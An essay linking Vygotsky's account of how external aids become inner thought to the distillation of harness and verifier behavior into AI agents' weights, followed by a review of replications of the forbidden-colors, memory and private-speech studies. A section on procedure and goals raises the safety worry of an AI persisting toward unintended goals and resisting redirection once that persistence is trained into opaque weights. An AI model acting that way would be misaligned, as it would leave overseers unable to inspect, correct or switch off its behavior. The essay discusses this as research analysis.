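# How external supports become internal: child development and the training of AI agents

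## The question and the terms it needs

Internalization is the process by which a behavior that first depends on outside help comes to occur without it. Developmental psychologists use the word when children learn to do alone what they once did with an adult, an idea that the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky worked out between 1926 and 1934. Machine-learning researchers use it when an AI system keeps a behavior after developers remove the instructions or software that first produced it.

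One example is the rule "check the result before you stop". When a child finishes a page of sums and gets up from the table, a parent tells her to check them first. If the parent forgets one evening, the child may not check them.

Software can enforce the same rule on an AI system. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) describes a setup in which an AI agent may propose that its task is complete, but a separate verifier with read-only access to the work decides whether to accept the claim. Unclear cases count as unfinished. The agent does not need to be inclined to check its work, because the task cannot close until the verifier passes it.

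The rule can also become a habit that needs neither parent nor program, as when the child checks her sums alone. In an AI counterpart, *Harness-Zero*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a second AI model review a first model's work step by step. When the first model was about to finish too early, the reviewer could substitute a step that tested the answer. They trained the first model on the corrected records, then removed the reviewer and its rules. On 47 chemistry problems, the original model had validated its final answer only when it ran inside special software. The trained model validated its answer unaided on 45 of them.

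These cases can look identical from the outside. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that undoes a bad change after a test fails. The repaired code is the same whether the model learned to do that, a written instruction recommended it, or the surrounding program forced it.

### Models, agents and training

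A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, a small piece at a time. Its weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine which continuation it produces. Training adjusts the weights, and in ordinary use they stay fixed. The context is the text the model is given when it responds, such as instructions, the conversation so far, documents, and the results of earlier actions. According to *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), the content of the context is the main influence on the quality of each response. A reminder in the context works only while it is there, whereas a change to the weights stays with the model in every context.

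*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that can plan to achieve goals, adapt as it works through multi-step tasks, and act on its environment with little or no human oversight. The agents discussed here are language models with software around them, called the harness or, in many papers, the scaffold. The harness assembles the context, runs the tools that the model calls, stores notes between steps and ends the loop. It can also overrule the model. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes "hooks", pieces of code that run at fixed points in the agent's work and can, for instance, block a command before it executes.

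Luo and colleagues write an agent as a triple, A = (M, R, H), where M is the model, H is the harness, and R is the reusable artifacts, such as memories and skill files (written instructions that the agent loads when a task calls for them). The division matters because a finding about the model alone may not hold for the whole agent. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) makes this point about safety tests, which it says rely on the unsubstantiated assumption that a bare model's answers reveal how an agent built on that model will act.

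A trajectory is the full record of an agent's attempt at a task, made up of messages, actions and the results of those actions. Developers can also use trajectories to train models. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect examples of contexts paired with the responses they want, and adjust an existing model's weights to make those responses more probable. For a trajectory with responses y₁, y₂, … in contexts c₁, c₂, …, training lowers the sum of −log p(yₜ | cₜ), which is large when the model gives the recorded responses a low probability. Reinforcement learning doesn't need recorded responses. The model attempts a task. A test suite, a human or another model scores the attempt, and training makes higher-scoring behavior more likely.

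Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the behavior of a teacher. The teacher can be a larger model or the same model with added support, either from a long prompt (context distillation) or from a harness (harness distillation). When the teacher is the same model with support, developers record its responses and train the student on them with the support left out of cₜ. The student learns to respond as it would have with the support.

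### Three meanings of internalization

When people say a rule has become internal, they may mean that the behavior continues without the support (retention), that it carries over to new situations (transfer), or that the agent now holds the rule as its own aim (adoption). Evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Retention is the usual meaning in machine learning, and the test for it is withdrawal: remove the support, keep the tasks and everything else the same, and measure whether the behavior remains. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, say that a student has internalized a harness when the student alone matches the accuracy of the original model inside that harness. *Internalizing Agent Experience into Diffusion Model Weights via On-Policy Context Distillation* (2026) turns a similar comparison into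 a number, the internalization gap:

gap = (score of the updated model without the learned skills) − (score of the original agent with them)

When the gap is zero, the new weights make up for everything the skills used to add to the score. A negative gap is the part of that contribution that training failed to move into the weights. Scores can be misleading, though, because a model may reach the right answer another way without checking anything. Ye and colleagues therefore also searched the trajectories for the behavior itself, which produced the figure of 45 in 47.

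Transfer is a stronger claim. A child who checks her sums may still hand in an essay full of misspellings. To test for transfer, an experimenter has to keep a whole kind of situation out of training. For a claim that an agent has learned a debugging strategy it can use across projects, Luo and colleagues require that the test projects contribute nothing to training, because different records of the same repair can contain the same solution. They also warn that a student which reproduces its teacher's explanation may rely on a different cue. For example, an agent might run a check whenever a certain file name appears, and so look careful on every task that includes such a file. One way to detect this is to change the evidence the agent cites for a decision and see whether the decision changes.

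Adoption is the hardest to establish. A child might check her sums because that is how one finishes homework or because she wants the answers to be right, and her behavior usually looks the same either way. Telling these motives apart requires a situation in which they would lead to different behavior. For an AI agent, an experimenter could break the usual check so that it passes everything, make checking take much more time or computation, or offer a higher score for skipping it, all with no supervisor and no instruction to verify. If the check is broken, an agent that aims at a correct result should look for another way to find errors, while an agent that has only the routine should run the check and stop. This test is much less decisive than withdrawal, because a broad enough set of habits would pass it and an agent that did care about the result could fail it by not noticing that the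 check was broken.

The reasons an agent writes down are weak evidence that it has internalized a support. In *EvoIn* (2026), a software agent rewrites trajectories before training so that steps that openly relied on the harness's instructions read as the model's own reasoning. A model trained on these trajectories may well write that it ought to verify the answer, and the rewriting is enough to explain why it does.

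### The argument

Coherence means consistency of behavior over time and across situations in the service of the same ends. The reason to care about internalization in AI systems is an argument about where coherence comes from and where it ends up:

1. External supports make agents more coherent.
2. Training on supported behavior reproduces that behavior without the support.
3. What lies in a model's weights is harder to read and to remove than a text or a program.
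4. So coherence that developers could once see and switch off becomes part of the agent.

The case that supports add coherence rests partly on how they work. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) note that a bare model has a finite context, keeps little or no memory between sessions, and tends to work out a long procedure afresh each time instead of repeating the same steps. Stored memory addresses the forgetting, and written skills address the variation. They conclude that agency comes from the coupling of model and harness, not from the model alone. There is also a practical result from LangChain, which makes software for building agents. In *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering*, Trivedy (2026) reports that the company's coding agent rose from the top 30 to the top 5 on Terminal Bench 2.0, a benchmark for coding agents, after changes to the harness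 only, and gives part of the credit to self-verification. This is a company's account of its own product, and a leaderboard rank measures success at tasks rather than coherence. Long tasks do require some steadiness, but better tools can also raise an agent's rank.

Results like the 45 in 47 leave little doubt that training can reproduce supported behavior, but this holds only for some behavior and some kinds of training. The form of the training records makes a large difference. In *SkillCore* (2026), a model with 8 billion weights still used external skills 2.6% of the time after training on records with the skill instructions removed, and 44.5% of the time after training on the same records with the instructions left in. Some supports also do more computation than the student can. Gai and colleagues found that students the same size as the original model could not match that model running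 inside a search harness, though larger students could.

The checking rule illustrates the claim about weights. A developer can read, date and delete the rule when it is a line in a skill file, but the weights contain no such line. Luo and colleagues describe this as a drawback of internalizing a procedure, which becomes "harder to inspect or update". Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping rules outside the model wherever inspection, approval or rollback matters. They add that a rule in software applies every time, while training only makes behavior more or less likely.

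The deleted text also doesn't list everything that training put into the model. *SIA* (2026) describes a system that alternates between changing an agent's harness and changing its weights. One round of weight training on a biological data task produced a step that had never come from the harness, which rounded estimated counts to whole, non-negative numbers. This addition was sensible, and it was easy to spot because it appeared in the code the model wrote. A disposition that appears only in rare situations would be much harder to find. But external text doesn't guarantee understanding either, since a developer can read every word of a prompt and still be wrong about its effect.

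The argument is weakest in the link between its premises, because the conclusion follows only if training changes the same kind of coherence that supports add. Suppose an agent stays on course for a week mainly because its harness keeps a task list and feeds it back into the context every morning. Training on that agent's trajectories might teach the model to check its work without making it any better at keeping track of tasks on its own. Ye and colleagues make a similar point when they note that some harness functions, such as managing the context, do not translate fully into responses that a student model could imitate.

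But coherence may move into the model without anyone trying to distill a harness. Zhou and colleagues observe that parts of the harness become redundant as models improve. For example, a model that reliably produces well-formed output needs less software to check the format.

### Procedure and goals

An old worry in AI safety is that a capable system will pursue a goal its developers did not intend and persist through obstacles, changes of setting and attempts to redirect it. This worry depends on the persistence as well as the bad goal. If the harness supplies the persistence, developers can easily remove it by deleting the task list or stopping the loop, and the model will not carry on by itself. But if training has moved the persistence into the weights, it stays with the model in every harness, including those other people build. Whether advanced AI systems would come to pursue goals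 steadily therefore depends partly on what kind of order training transfers from the harness to the weights.

It is easy to confuse a coherent procedure with coherent goals. An agent has a coherent procedure when it works in the same disciplined way on every task, planning first, looking before it edits, and testing the result. It has coherent goals when it works toward the same ends across tasks and situations, even when nobody has asked it to. An accountant who reconciles every ledger to the last cent has a coherent procedure, but she may do this for a charity or an embezzler, and we can't tell from her careful work which she would rather serve.

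The evidence so far is about procedures rather than goals. Ye and colleagues tracked 28 behaviors that the harness had induced, such as inspecting a spreadsheet before editing it, reloading the file after saving, and not repeating a call that has already failed. The goal came from the task each time, and the trained model would presumably check its work just as carefully if given a different request. *Training with Harnesses* (2026) also reports on a procedure, a habit of planning mathematical solutions that remained after the planning harness was removed. To find evidence about goals, researchers would need to vary the instructions, the prompt and the setting, and see whether the agent's choices keep favoring one outcome that was not requested in any of them.

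Procedure is still relevant to the worry, because planning and checking make an agent better at whatever it pursues. Without them, an agent with a harmful goal would often fail through its own mistakes. Supports could also conceivably give a model new goals. Zhou and colleagues expect plans and goals to become lasting objects in the harness, stored outside the model where people can inspect and revise them. Trajectories recorded under one such goal could train a model to pursue it after the file is gone, by the same process that moved the checking rule into the model. None of the 28 behaviors is an example of this.

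## Vygotsky's account of how outside help becomes thought, 1926–1934

Vygotsky (1896–1934) worked in Moscow with two younger psychologists, Alexander Luria and Aleksej Leont'ev. They wanted to know how children come to control their own attention, memory and actions, and they argued that other people control these first. In the example of the sums, the parent starts by reminding the child to check them. Later the child may mutter "check them" to herself, and eventually she checks without saying anything.

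Vygotsky and Luria (1930) set out the theory most fully in *Tool and symbol in child development*. They seem to have written it for a handbook of child psychology, which did not print it. A Russian version appeared in 1984.

### What counts as "higher"

In the 1920s many psychologists gave children the puzzles that Wolfgang Köhler had devised for chimpanzees, such as using a stick to pull in fruit. Some concluded that a three-year-old solves them in almost the same way as an ape. Vygotsky and Luria agreed that Köhler's apes were intelligent, but they thought children solve problems differently once they begin to talk. An ape depends on what it can see, and may notice a stick but ignore it a moment later when it turns toward the fruit, while a child who talks can go looking for a stick that is out of sight.

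They called a mental function higher when a person controls it with signs. A sign, in their sense, is anything people use to influence behavior, including their own, such as a word, a pointing finger or a knot in a handkerchief, whereas a tool acts on things. A loud bang catches anyone's attention, but voluntary attention can keep a child on a dull page while something more interesting happens next door. Someone who ties a knot to remember an errand is using a sign to control her own memory. Planning is higher because the child says what she will do before she does it. They also argued that languages, number systems and ways of keeping records come out of human history, and that biological growth alone would not give a child the functions that depend on them.

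As further evidence, they described people with aphasia, who had lost the use of speech. When these patients faced an unfamiliar practical problem, they made no plan and reacted to whatever caught their eye. But brain damage can harm speech and planning together, so this evidence doesn't show that planning depends on speech.

### First between people, then within one

Vygotsky and Luria state the theory's most basic law as "every symbolic activity of the child was once a social form of co-operation". A higher mental function therefore appears twice, first shared between people and then within the child.

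Leont'ev gives a simple example in *The development of voluntary attention in the child*, a chapter of his 1931 book that came out in English in 1932. A child who is reading begins to flag, an adult promises a reward, and the child goes on. At this point the adult is deliberately regulating the child's attention by arranging what will keep him reading. When the child sets up incentives or reminders for himself, he does both the reading and the regulating.

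Vygotsky and Luria saw something like this in their own tool puzzles. A young child who could not reach an object would stop and ask the experimenter to move it nearer. The request contained a plan for someone else to carry out. When the experimenter left the room, the child began to make such suggestions to himself, and gradually to act on them. At first children also described what they had just done, but over a series of sessions their words began to come before the action and direct it. The same thing happens with drawing, where a small child draws first and then says what the picture is, while an older one names it before starting.

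These observations fit the law but are far from establishing it for every mental function. By the researchers' own account, a child who asks for help mostly knows what needs doing, so she may be expressing a plan she formed alone. Speech also clearly comes from other people, but it is a stronger claim that the higher forms of memory and attention do too. To study that claim, the group needed a way to observe a mental process from outside.

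### A task and a spare object

Their method was double stimulation, which Vygotsky described in *The problem of the cultural development of the child*, published in Russian in 1928 and in English a year later. The experimenter gives the child a task too hard to do unaided and an unrelated object, such as paper, string or lead shot, that the child may find a way to use. Psychologists of the time usually presented a stimulus and recorded the reaction, without seeing what happened in between. In double stimulation, the child moves cards or tears paper, so the experimenter can also see how the child reaches the result. Vygotsky compared this to tying a string to a fish to trace its path under water.

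Luria's *The Child and his Behavior* (1930) describes a typical session. An experimenter read ten numbers aloud to a child of six or seven, who could usually repeat two or three, four at most. The experimenter then gave the child a piece of paper and said it would help. At first the child saw no connection. After several attempts he would start tearing off bits of paper to match each number, although some children put all the bits in one heap and then could not tell where one number ended and the next began. Pupils in their first year of school instead tried to make written numerals out of whatever they had, and would laboriously arrange pellets of shot into the shape of a 1 when a single pellet would have done.

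Vygotsky drew the difference between direct and aided remembering as a triangle. In direct remembering, one association joins A to B. With an aid there are two, from A to a sign X and from X to B. In 1928 he held that both links are ordinary conditioned associations and that only their arrangement is new. Two years later Vygotsky and Luria went further, because they noticed that an association need not run backward. A child may choose a picture because of a word, then look at the picture and think of something else. The picture works as a reminder only once the child understands what it is for.

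### The forbidden-colors game

Leont'ev adapted a children's game in which players must not say "black", "white", "yes" or "no". An experimenter asked 18 questions, seven of them about colors, in a conversational tone, and the player had to answer each one promptly in a single word. The first round had no other rules. In the second, a player could win a prize only by avoiding two forbidden colors and never naming any color twice. The third round kept these rules but changed the two forbidden colors. It also added nine colored cards that the experimenter said would help. If a child did not discover how to use the cards, the experimenter explained how and played a fourth round.

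One good method is to put the forbidden colors aside, look over the remaining cards before answering, and turn each one face down once its color has been used. Nastya, who was 13, made four mistakes without the cards. With them she made only one, on a question she answered without looking at them.

The table gives the average number of wrong answers to the seven color questions.

| Age | Players | Without cards | With cards | Difference |
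|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–6 | 7 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| 8–9 | 7 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 10–13 | 8 | 3.1 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| 22–27 | 8 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The cards barely helped the youngest children. One five-year-old kept answering "white" because the white card had caught his eye. A couple of children hid the forbidden colors and then ignored the other cards. Some copied the movements of older children who used the cards properly, but it didn't help them. Schoolchildren cut their errors by half or more with the cards, though a few of the younger ones followed them so faithfully that they named colors that made no sense as answers.

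Among adults the gap shrank again, mostly because they did much better without cards. Leont'ev concluded that they were still using signs, but now in their heads, and he called this change "ingrowing". On his reading, the gap opens when children learn to guide themselves with external aids and closes when they can do so inwardly. The table supports the first half of this account well. Between the ages of five and thirteen, errors without cards hardly fell, while errors with cards almost disappeared. If attention had simply matured, errors should have fallen in both conditions.

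The second half rests more on how the adults behaved. Many laid the cards out and looked at them without touching any. One woman explained that she had seen from the cards which colors she could and could not mention, so she must have been keeping track of the used ones in her head. Leont'ev thought her transition was half finished, because she still had the cards in front of her but was already marking them mentally.

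The closing gap shows that unaided performance improved, but not how. Adults might simply be better at holding back a forbidden word. Leont'ev also compared different people, with no more than eight in a group and nobody between 14 and 21, when most of the change must have taken place. And because the older children already made only 0.3 errors with cards, the gap could hardly do anything but narrow from that point.

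### The same shape in memory

In the memory experiments, children heard a list of words and chose a picture card to help them remember each one. The cards did not show the words, so the child had to find or invent a connection. A ten-year-old chose a picture of a crayfish on the seashore for "theater", explaining that the crayfish looks at the pretty pebbles under the water and that they are like a theater to him. Much younger children often failed to use the cards as signs. One who was asked to remember "sun" with a picture of an axe pointed to a small yellow spot in the drawing and said it was the sun.

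Luria gives these averages for words recalled. The last column is the difference between the two before it.

| Age | Without pictures | With pictures | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 2.12 | 2.85 | 0.73 |
| 5–7 | 4.55 | 8.25 | 3.70 |
| 7–12 | 6.75 | 12.03 | 5.28 |
| 12–15 | 7.88 | 13.09 | 5.21 |
| 20–30 | 10.03 | 14.28 | 4.25 |

On a graph, the two lines start close together, spread apart and then come closer again, which is why the group called the figure a parallelogram. The group gave the same explanation as for the colors. Young children cannot use the pictures, schoolchildren depend on them, and older people make up connections without needing them.

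The gap narrows much less here, with the gain falling only from 5.28 words to 4.25. The lists seem to have had 15 words, so adults with pictures were too close to a perfect score to do much better. Luria also expressed the gain as a proportion of the unaided score. He printed 0.93 for ages 7 to 12, but his averages give 0.78. With that corrected, the proportional gain is greatest at ages 5 to 7, earlier than his account of the schoolchild's dependence on outward signs would suggest.

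A better test follows the same child over time. Vygotsky and Luria report that they measured individual children's unaided memory before and after a series of sessions with external aids. It doubled or tripled, even in a child with an intellectual disability. This is close to a withdrawal test, and it is their most direct evidence that working with external signs improves what children can later remember without them. However, they describe no child who spent the same time practicing without aids, so some of the improvement may have come from practice alone.

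### How a sign turns inward

Vygotsky divided the development from outside help to thought into four stages, which he called a first hypothetical scheme. In the first, the child responds directly and remembers whatever happens to stick. The second is a short period of "naive psychology", in which she knows the outward form of an aid but not how it works. She may recite "one, two, three" without counting anything. One child at this stage, asked how many fingers an adult had, replied that she could only count her own. In the third stage the child uses the sign properly and counts on her fingers. In the fourth she no longer needs her fingers and counts in her head.

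The final step can happen in several ways. A child who always works with the same row of pictures may learn the row by heart and attach new words to the pictures she remembers. Sometimes the sign drops out, as a surgical stitch becomes unnecessary once the tissue has joined. If she has used pictures to remember which key to press at each signal, with enough practice she needs only the signal. Or she may grasp the principle and start using whatever she already knows as a reminder. The practiced reaction covers only the signals she has practiced, which is retention in the terms used earlier. A child who has grasped the principle can also apply it in situations that look quite different, which is transfer.

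Vygotsky and Luria insisted that an outward operation changes as it becomes internal. A person who remembers with inner signs does so largely by comparing, combining and looking for relations, which is thinking rather than memory in the ordinary sense. The result is still called memory, but they regarded it as a new function with its own laws. An operation can also become cruder at first when it moves inward, since a child's talk to herself is less well formed than her conversation.

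They wrote that many functions never develop past the stage of the external sign. Leont'ev likewise saw two lines of development after the first use of signs, one leading inward and the other to better external signs, such as writing. For example, a new lecturer brings a thick sheaf of notes and years later almost never looks at the few scraps of paper she has, but most people go on writing down telephone numbers.

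### Talking to oneself: the dispute with Piaget

Vygotsky's most detailed case of rebuilding is inner speech, the silent talk that accompanies thinking. He developed his account in opposition to the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who had recorded what children say while they play. Piaget called talk egocentric when the child isn't trying to communicate and often doesn't care whether anyone is listening. Such talk made up 44 to 47 percent of what children said in their seventh year. Piaget thought it did nothing useful for them. In his view, it reflected a kind of thought halfway between private, wishful fantasy and reasoning adapted to other people, and it died out at seven or eight, when children began to want to work together.

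Vygotsky and Luria published a one-page paper, *The function and fate of egocentric speech* (1930), in the volume of the Ninth International Congress of Psychology. Vygotsky replied to Piaget at greater length in a preface to the 1932 Russian edition of Piaget's first two books, and an abridged translation of the preface appears in *Thinking and Speaking*. He reversed Piaget's order of development, arguing that speech is social from the start, that part of it splits off as speech for oneself, and that this part later falls silent.

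If talking to oneself is useful, children should do more of it when they are in difficulty. To test this, Vygotsky gave children drawing tasks but left out the paper or a pencil they needed. The share of their speech that was egocentric, or addressed to themselves, was almost double that of children who met no such obstacle. One child, lacking a blue pencil, decided aloud to use a red one and wet it so that it would look blue. Another was drawing a streetcar when his pencil broke. He muttered "It's broken", took up watercolors and painted a streetcar that had been in an accident. Older children who ran into trouble often looked the situation over in silence, and when the experimenter asked what they had been thinking, their answers resembled what younger children said out loud.

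Piaget could have accepted that children talk more when frustrated. The experiments that Vygotsky considered decisive appear in the last chapter of his last book, *Thinking and Speech* (1934). If egocentric speech came from a lack of social adjustment, he reasoned, then cutting a child off from listeners should set it free. If it had not yet fully separated from conversation, it should fade when conversation became impossible. He measured it in an ordinary group and then changed the setting:

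| Change | Fall in egocentric speech |
|---|---|
| Other children were deaf or spoke another language | To zero in most cases, and to about an eighth on average in the rest |
| Child sat among strangers, apart from the group or alone | To about a sixth |
| Child sat far from the others, could not hear himself over loud noise, or had to whisper | To a little under a fifth |

The results went against Piaget every time. The first row is the most persuasive, because the child still had company and lost only the chance of being understood. The last is weak, because a rule against speaking aloud will reduce audible speech whatever its purpose. Vygotsky gives ratios but not the number of children or remarks. A child in strange surroundings may also just be shy. The 1930 manuscript contains an observation that seems to conflict with these results: Vygotsky and Luria say that egocentric speech increased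 at once when the experimenter left the room or stopped answering questions. Both findings could be true, since being refused help in the middle of a problem is different from sitting down among strangers, but then the absence of a listener does not have a single effect.

Vygotsky also argued from the form of egocentric speech, which he found becomes harder to follow between the ages of three and seven, even as it becomes rarer. At three it is much like talk to others, but by seven it is so clipped and fragmentary that an outsider can barely understand it, because a person doesn't need to tell herself what she is talking about. If egocentric speech were fading into ordinary conversation, it should become easier to follow. In his view, the sound disappears because the talk has already changed into something that would not work as conversation, so inner speech is more than "speech minus sound".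 He compared the conclusion that egocentric speech dies out to thinking that a child has stopped counting because she no longer uses her fingers.

### The zone of proximal development

The zone of proximal development, the idea for which teachers now know Vygotsky best, takes up only part of chapter 6 of *Thinking and Speech*. It is the difference between what a child can do with help and what she can do alone. Vygotsky asks the reader to imagine two children who both solve problems at the level of an eight-year-old when they work alone. An adult then gives each of them harder problems and some help, such as a demonstration, a leading question or the first step of the solution. With this help, one child reaches the level of a twelve-year-old and the other that of a nine-year-old, so the first child's zone is four years and the second's is one.

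He argued that an ordinary test measures only the functions that have finished developing, so these two children get the same result. Helping a child reveals the functions that are still forming, because she can use a demonstration only if she is already close to understanding it. The five-year-olds who copied the older children's movements with the colored cards were apparently not close enough. Vygotsky concluded that good teaching runs a little ahead of development and draws it forward.

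The zone of proximal development follows from the law of two appearances. If mental functions exist between people before they exist within one person, then what a child manages with an adult today can help predict what she will later manage alone. But two children who gain equally from an adult's help could retain very different amounts, and nobody can tell until the adult stops helping. Vygotsky gave no procedure for deciding how much help to offer or when to withdraw it. Researchers took up that problem in the tutoring studies of the 1970s.

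## Tests and criticisms of Vygotsky's account since the 1960s

Vygotsky's group worked with small numbers of children and often did not report how many. But others could test his theory's prediction that children first talk themselves through a hard task aloud and later do so silently. American psychologists began testing it in the 1960s, after the first English translation of Vygotsky's last book appeared in 1962.

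### Naming pictures under a space helmet

Flavell, Beach and Chinsky published the best-known experiment in 1966. They tested 60 children in Rochester, New York, 20 each from kindergarten, second grade and fifth grade, aged about 5, 7 and 10. An experimenter pointed to several pictures, and the child had to point to the same ones in the same order, either at once or after 15 seconds. During the wait, the child wore a toy space helmet with the visor down so that a lip-reader could watch for the names of the pictures. The task did not require speech, and nobody told the children to speak.

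Only 2 of the 20 kindergartners named the pictures to themselves, compared with 12 second graders and 17 fifth graders. Flavell and colleagues called this a production deficiency, meaning that young children don't produce the words that would help them remember.

In *Multilab Direct Replication of Flavell, Beach, and Chinsky (1966)*, Elliott, Morey and colleagues (2021) repeated the 1966 experiment in 17 laboratories with 977 children, mostly in Europe and the United States. They added a group of six-year-olds and gave each child 16 lists instead of 6.

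| Age | Never spoke | Spoke on 1–7 lists | Spoke on 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | 36% | 40% |
| 6 | 11% | 33% | 56% |
| 7 | 7% | 27% | 66% |
| 10 | 6% | 17% | 77% |

(The percentages come from counts that add up to all 977 children, although Elliott and colleagues write that they excluded 61 who could not name every picture.)

Speech again increased between ages five and seven, but the youngest children were no longer nearly silent. Of the five-year-olds, 76 percent spoke at least once, compared with 10 percent in 1966. More lists gave them more chances to speak, and more of them may have been used to talking to adults at preschool. It is uncertain whether speech increased further after seven. Almost all seven-year-olds spoke at least once, so that share had little room to grow, and the increase in how often children spoke narrowly missed statistical significance.

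Vygotsky would have expected ten-year-olds to speak aloud less, but they did not. One defense of his account is that the task was still hard for them. They could remember a little over four pictures on average, the longest lists had five, and Vygotsky had found that children speak more when a task is difficult. A second defense is that the scoring also counted murmurs and silent lip movements, so the scores would still have included speech that was becoming internal. This defense is weak because the laboratories reported that audible speech was much more common than silent lip movement.

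Children of five and six who spoke remembered longer lists than those who didn't. In a final round, the experimenter told every child to name the pictures aloud, and memory improved, most clearly among the younger children. This is better evidence that speaking helps memory, because the first result could simply mean that talkative children have better memories. The final round always came last, but practice is an unlikely explanation, because children under ten had done slightly worse on the second earlier task than on the first. By age ten, speaking made little difference. Memory also improved with age among children who stayed silent, so self-directed speech cannot account for all of the improvement with age.

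Elliott and colleagues also asked the children how they had remembered. Among those who had spoken during the task, 40 of 151 five-year-olds mentioned using words, compared with 174 of 195 ten-year-olds. Young children are poor at describing what they do, but the difference fits Vygotsky's idea that children begin using a sign before they use it deliberately.

A 1967 follow-up by Keeney, Cannizzo and Flavell bears more directly on internalization. They found first graders who did not rehearse and got them to whisper the names of the pictures. These children then remembered about as much as those who rehearsed without prompting. When the experimenter left the choice to them, more than half stopped whispering. For these children, a short period of rehearsing on instruction had not made it a habit, even though it had helped them remember.

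### What happens when people cannot talk to themselves

Vygotsky's claim that children talk to themselves more when a task gets harder holds only up to a point. In 2005 Fernyhough and Fradley gave five- and six-year-olds the Tower of London, a puzzle that involves moving colored balls between pegs to match a pattern. Private speech, as talking to oneself is now usually called, increased with difficulty at first but fell on the hardest problems. Perhaps children have little to say to themselves about a problem they cannot begin to solve. Children who used more private speech did better at the time, but the amount they used did not predict how well they did later.

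Researchers cannot hear inner speech, so they study it in adults by blocking it. Volunteers repeat a word or a few letters aloud while doing a task, which occupies the speech system. A comparison task, such as tapping a foot, shows how much of the drop in performance comes from doing two things at once.

Emerson and Miyake used this method in 2003 with arithmetic problems that required people to switch between operations, such as adding and subtracting. Repeating letters aloud slowed switching much more than foot-tapping did. The slowdown was smaller when the page showed a plus or minus sign beside each problem. People who can see the sign have less need to remind themselves which operation comes next, so the silent word and the printed sign seem to serve the same purpose. This is good evidence that adults direct themselves with inner signs, although it doesn't show where those signs came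 from. The results for adult planning are less consistent. Blocking speech impaired performance on the Tower of London in some experiments and had no effect in others.

### The closing gap, tried again

In the forbidden-colors game, colored cards helped schoolchildren a great deal and adults much less, and Leont'ev argued from this that signs turn inward. René van der Veer, a Dutch historian of psychology, repeated the game in 1994 with 80 people. *¿Cómo interpretar el “Juego de los colores prohibidos”?* (Wyszengrad, 2020) reports his results and disputes his reading of them. *El desarrollo de la atención voluntaria* (Wyszengrad, 2024) describes another replication in Argentina, with only four people in each age group.

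The next table compares the three studies. Each cell shows how many fewer errors participants made on average with the cards and, in brackets, that reduction as a share of their errors without the cards.

| Age group | Leont'ev, 30 people | 1994 replication, 80 people | Argentine replication, 16 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–6 | 0.3 (8%) | 0.2 (6%) | 0 (0%) |
| 8–9 | 1.8 (55%) | 0.2 (8%) | 1.25 (56%) |
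| 10–13 | 2.8 (90%) | 0.6 (27%) | 2.0 (73%) |
| Adults | 0.8 (57%) | 0.5 (31%) | 0.75 (75%) |

Adults make few errors even without cards, so cards can't reduce their error count by much. The percentages are the share of errors that cards remove, which allows for this. If adults had replaced the cards with signs in their heads, real cards should remove a smaller share of their remaining errors. That happened in Leont'ev's data but in neither replication. The Argentine percentages are very rough, since the four adults made four errors in total without cards and one with them.

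In van der Veer's larger study, schoolchildren barely showed the dependence on cards that was supposed to become internal. Errors without cards fell steadily with age, from 3.4 among the youngest to 1.6 among adults. Leont'ev's strongest argument against simple maturation had been that performance without cards hardly improved before adolescence, but in this study it clearly improved.

Van der Veer added two rounds in which the experimenter explained how to use the cards and allowed joke answers, such as saying that the sea is red. The average number of errors among eight- and nine-year-olds fell from 2.1 to 0.9, and then to 0.3. Van der Veer credited the joke answers, and concluded that inner methods can come from the outside world without starting as objects like colored cards. But the experimenter gave both instructions together, so the study can't separate their effects.

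Wyszengrad replies that, for Vygotsky, the child takes in the rules for using the card, not the card itself, and can then apply those rules to words. Wyszengrad adds that a trick the experimenter has just explained is hardly evidence of an inner resource. Both points are fair, but the first makes the theory harder to test, because if any verbal strategy can count as an internalized rule for using cards, nearly any improvement will seem to confirm it.

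Wyszengrad concluded from the Argentine study that the game does demonstrate internalization, because looking over the cards before answering was the most common strategy and the only one that appeared in every age group. However, a person who looks at the cards is still using an external aid. The study is more useful for its description of a five-year-old who picked up a card of a permitted color and gave that color as the answer to every color question. He knew the cards had something to do with the game but not how they could help, much like children in Vygotsky's stage of "naive psychology".

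The memory experiments have fared better. *Factual and Theoretical Status of the Memory Development Parallelogram* (2020) reviews a long Russian dispute over Leont'ev's graph and describes a 2008 replication that found a similar pattern with age. The replication also tested letters instead of pictures as reminders, and preschoolers remembered fewer words with letters than with no aid. Most children in late preschool and early school applied the first-letter rule correctly, but it did not help them remember more. A support can therefore hinder someone who is still learning to use it, and may not help even when used correctly.

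Leont'ev's original age groups overlapped so much that a 12-year-old could belong to any of three. The critic P. A. Myasoed pointed out that adults still remember more with pictures, so the graph's lines for memory with and without pictures never meet. The article answers that remembering with pictures is an easier task. But in defending the graph, it gives up the famous conclusion that the graph shows internalization. According to the article, Leont'ev knew that comparing people of different ages could not reveal internalization, and he always put the word in quotation marks.

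### Was there ever a purely natural mind?

Vygotsky held that biology provides "lower" functions, such as direct perception and involuntary memory, and that culture builds the higher ones on top of them. In *Vygotsky's Theory of the Higher Psychological Processes*, Van der Veer and van IJzendoorn (1985) argue that he separated the two too sharply. He wrote about attention in the first years of life as if it depended only on the growth of the nervous system, and about social influence as if it began with speech. But babies and mothers communicate well before the babies can talk, and children also learn from handling objects that other people have made and arranged.

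Some of the evidence came from Leont'ev's later colleagues in Kharkov, in Soviet Ukraine. Zinchenko found that children of different ages move their eyes over an object in different patterns, and the group took this to mean that even looking is learned. Asnin gave children a series of increasingly difficult problems. Those who worked through the whole series could solve the hardest ones, while those who were shown the solution at the start could copy it but could not extend it to a harder problem.

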